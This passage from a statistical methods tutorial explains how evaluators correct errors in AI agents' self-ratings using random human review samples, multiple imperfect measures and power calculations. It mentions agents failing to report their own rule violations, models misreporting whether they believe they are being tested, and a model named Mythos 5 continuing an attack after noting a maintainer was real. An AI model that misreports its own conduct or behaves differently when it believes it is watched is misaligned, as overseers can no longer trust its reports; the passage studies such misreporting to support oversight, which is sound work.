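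### Correcting an outcome with a random validation sample

The methods so far can fail if the error is related to the wrong variable. Two newer ones, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, allow any pattern of error in the self-ratings. In exchange, they need trusted scores for a sample that the evaluator has drawn with known probabilities. For a rating used as the outcome, they work as follows:

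1. Draw transcripts at random for review, and record each transcript's probability π of selection.
2. Have reviewers score the selected transcripts to obtain T.
3. Make a prediction g of the true value for every transcript. Prediction-powered inference can use the self-rating itself. Design-based supervised learning trains a small statistical model on the reviewed transcripts to predict T from the self-rating and other variables. To avoid overfitting, it predicts each part of the data with a model trained on the other parts.
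4. Replace the outcome with g for transcripts without a review, and with g + (T − g) ÷ π for those with one.
5. Run the regression on the new outcome.

Suppose a transcript has a prediction of 3, a true severity of 5 and a 20% chance of review. If it is reviewed, its new outcome is 3 + (5 − 3) ÷ 0.2 = 13. If not, the outcome stays at 3. The average is 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 3 = 5, the true severity. The prediction cancels out of the average, so a bad prediction makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

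*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduced design-based supervised learning for labels that language models assign to documents. In one simulation, the labels were 90% accurate, but the uncorrected 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 40% of the time. With 100 trusted labels from a data set on misinformation, the corrected interval contained the true value 96% of the time.

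Every transcript must have some chance of review. Reviewers may pick transcripts with high self-ratings more often, as long as the company knows how much more often. But if they never review jobs that the agent rated 0, they cannot correct for violations that it does not report. The sample must also come from the jobs under study, so a correction estimated before a training change may be wrong afterwards.

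Now suppose a company has realigned a harmful model and wants to know how far its harmfulness fell. The old and new versions each write 5,000 answers and rate them from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Average self-rated harm falls by 0.48. Reviewers score 100 randomly drawn answers from each version. Compared with their scores, the average error in the self-ratings fell by 0.20, so the correction is +0.20:

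corrected effect = −0.48 + 0.20 = −0.28

The GPT-4.1 models realigned on trivia showed the same changes on average, but the rest of this example is invented. If the self-ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 within each version, the standard error of the self-rated effect is √(2 × 0.09 ÷ 5,000) = 0.006. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the correction is √(2 × 0.0625 ÷ 100) = 0.035. The standard error of the corrected effect is then √(0.006² + 0.035²) ≈ 0.036.

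| Data used | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 self-ratings | −0.48 | −0.49 to −0.47 |
| 10,000 self-ratings and 200 reviews | −0.28 | −0.35 to −0.21 |

The interval becomes six times as wide, and almost all of its width comes from the 200 reviews. More self-ratings would hardly narrow it, but four times as many reviews would nearly halve it.

If the reviewers' scores also have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 200 reviews alone would give a margin of error of 0.083, compared with 0.070 when the company adds the self-ratings. This gain is modest, and adding self-ratings can also increase the margin of error. If self-ratings and reviewers' scores have equal variance and a correlation below 0.5, using the self-rating directly as the prediction gives a larger margin of error than ignoring it. A trained prediction largely avoids this problem because it gives less weight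 to an uninformative rating.

Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, found both results when they tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B as text annotators. On a data set of online comments, some of them hate speech, regression coefficients estimated from human labels alone had a typical error of 5.2 percentage points. Using each model's most likely label directly as the prediction raised the error to 5.7 to 6.2 points, while using a trained prediction lowered it to 4.8 to 4.9.

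The models did better still when they gave a probability for each category. In Wang and Li's three data sets, a trained prediction based on these probabilities reduced the error by 8% to 21% compared with using the same number of human labels alone. An evaluator who plans a correction should therefore ask the agent how likely it is that it broke a rule, not just whether it did. But without human labels, the probabilities did better than the single labels in only five of nine comparisons.

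### The same correction for a predictor

Egami and colleagues designed their original method for outcomes, but the same idea works for a predictor. A slope is a covariance divided by a variance, so the evaluator corrects each one. In the example where the agent skipped its final check in half the jobs, the self-ratings gave a slope of −0.28 instead of the true 0.5. A large random validation sample would supply the following corrections.

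| | From self-ratings | Correction from reviews | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance with complaints | −1.75 | +3.75 | 2 |
| Variance of the predictor | 6.25 | −2.25 | 4 |
| Slope | −0.28 | | 0.5 |

The company needs only the number of complaints for the reviewed jobs and accurate scores from the reviewers, even if it doesn't know that the skipped check caused the problem.

The accuracy of the reviewers' scores matters more when the rating is the predictor than when it is the outcome. Random noise in their scores doesn't bias a corrected training effect, but it inflates the corrected variance of a predictor. With a noise variance of 0.5, the slope for complaints would be 2 ÷ 4.5 = 0.44. The company can estimate the noise variance from disagreements between the reviewers and subtract it, as long as the reviewers don't make the same mistakes.

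### Three imperfect measures in place of trusted scores

If trusted scores are unavailable, several different imperfect measures may be enough to correct for the error. Egami and Shin (2026) developed a way to do this for yes-or-no and other categorical labels in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*. Its central assumption is that the measures make independent mistakes once the true value and other recorded features, such as text length, are held fixed.

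Suppose an agent, an LLM judge and a contractor each report whether a job contained a violation. There are eight possible patterns of answers, such as yes-yes-no, and their frequencies add up to 1, so only seven can vary freely. The seven unknowns are the share of jobs with a violation and the sensitivity and specificity of each of the three measures. The frequencies are enough to calculate these unknowns if the measures' mistakes are independent, each measure is informative, and at least one gives a "yes" more often when there is a violation.

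The evaluator can then rescale each answer so that it is right on average:

rescaled answer = (answer − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, rescaling turns a "yes" into 1.29 and a "no" into −0.14, so that jobs with a violation average 1 and jobs without one average 0. Egami and Shin combine products of two and three rescaled answers, so that small mistakes in the estimated error rates nearly cancel, and use the result as an outcome or a predictor.

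They tested the method on 1,412 online complaints from China. The predictor was whether a complaint accused local officials of wrongdoing, and the outcome was whether officials reported the complaint to their superiors. With expert labels, the coefficient was −1.04. Labels from GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama 4, each used alone, gave coefficients from −1.87 to −0.39. The combined estimate was −0.84. In repeated samples, its 95% interval contained the expert result 86% of the time, compared with 98% for design-based supervised learning with 500 expert labels. The shortfall may come from mistakes the models share, since two of the three are from OpenAI.

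Asking one agent the same question three times would violate the assumption. Suppose 30% of jobs contain a violation, but the agent fails to recognise a third of them and denies those in every run. Its other answers reflect what it recognised, apart from random error. The three answers are then independent given what the agent recognised, but not given what it did. The method would therefore estimate that 20% of jobs contain a violation and treat the unrecognised ones as clean.

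With four or more measures, an evaluator can test whether independent errors could produce the observed patterns. But repeated answers from this agent would pass the test, because they fit the model perfectly when the wrong value is treated as the true one. Egami and Shin recommend measures whose errors have different causes, and allow related measures to count as one group. All the agent's self-ratings could form one group, judges from another company a second, and independent human labels a third, even if those labels are not very accurate. If the company can also obtain a few trusted scores, it can use the combined estimate as the prediction g in the earlier procedure, and the errors no longer need to be independent.

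### What the corrections cost

Corrections reduce false findings but can leave an evaluator with too little precision to detect real ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off using 37 annotation tasks from published social science. They had 18 models label the texts and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether one party's manifestos are further to the right on economics. They compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

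Even with the best models tested, such as GPT-4o, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. This figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant result for 26% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels failed to show it 32% of the time and showed it in the opposite direction 4% of the time. The risk of a wrong conclusion had no clear relationship with how well human annotators agreed on a task.

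Mixing human labels with the models' labels, without any correction, left the false positive rate at 30% or more. Design-based supervised learning and a related method lowered it to about the rate for human labels alone, but they missed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture did. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave the fewest wrong conclusions, though about 20% of the conclusions were still wrong.

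Much of this loss of precision reflects real uncertainty. In the realignment example, the corrected standard error of 0.036 is small enough to detect an effect of −0.28. If the company were comparing two good methods that differ by 0.05, it would detect the difference only about 28% of the time and would need nearly 900 reviews to raise that to 80%. Wang and Li's results are more encouraging about adding model labels to human ones, but they used newer models and measured the size of the errors instead of counting significant results.

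Baumann and colleagues studied labels of other people's texts, such as tweets and party manifestos. Their 31% is not an estimate for self-ratings, where the training under study can also change the rater. Their warning about choosing among prompts probably applies to self-ratings too. A researcher choosing among the study's models and prompts could have found a significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none. Evaluators can guard against this by settling the wording of a self-rating question before they see the results and by reporting every version they tried.

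### When the true value is a belief

No reviewer can score a model's belief about being tested, so an evaluator has no ordinary validation sample. The evaluator can instead create cases where the belief should be known, for example by giving the model clear evidence that a situation is real in a random half of the runs, and then estimate how often the model's statements contradict that evidence. Applying this error rate elsewhere assumes that the model accepted the evidence and that it reports other beliefs equally well. Mythos 5 continued its attack after writing in its notes that the maintainer was real, which shows how hard it is to check whether a model accepted the evidence.

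Egami and Shin's approach could in principle combine a model's statement, a probe of its activations and some third measure. But a probe trained on the model's own statements would reproduce their errors, and behaviour can't be used to measure belief if it is also the outcome. Even if the errors in the three measures were independent, the method would recover whatever the measures have in common, which might be the presence of obvious test cues rather than a belief.

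An evaluator can instead calculate how much misreporting would explain a result. Suppose the share of runs in which a model says it is being tested falls from 40% to 25% after a training change, and the model never says so falsely. If the model believes it is being tested in half of the runs both before and after the change, a fall in sensitivity (the share of those runs in which it says so) from 0.8 to 0.5 would produce the whole drop. The same relative fall in sensitivity, three eighths, would produce the drop for any other share of runs with the belief, as long as that share stayed constant. The evaluator can report this threshold and let readers judge whether the training could plausibly have had such an effect.

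Some purposes do not require knowing what the model believes. If a monitor flags every run in which a model says the situation is real, its designers need to know how often those runs end in harm. The predictor is then the statement itself, so there is no reporting error to correct. But training that changes what the model says or does can change the relationship between the statement and harm, and the designers would then have to estimate it again.
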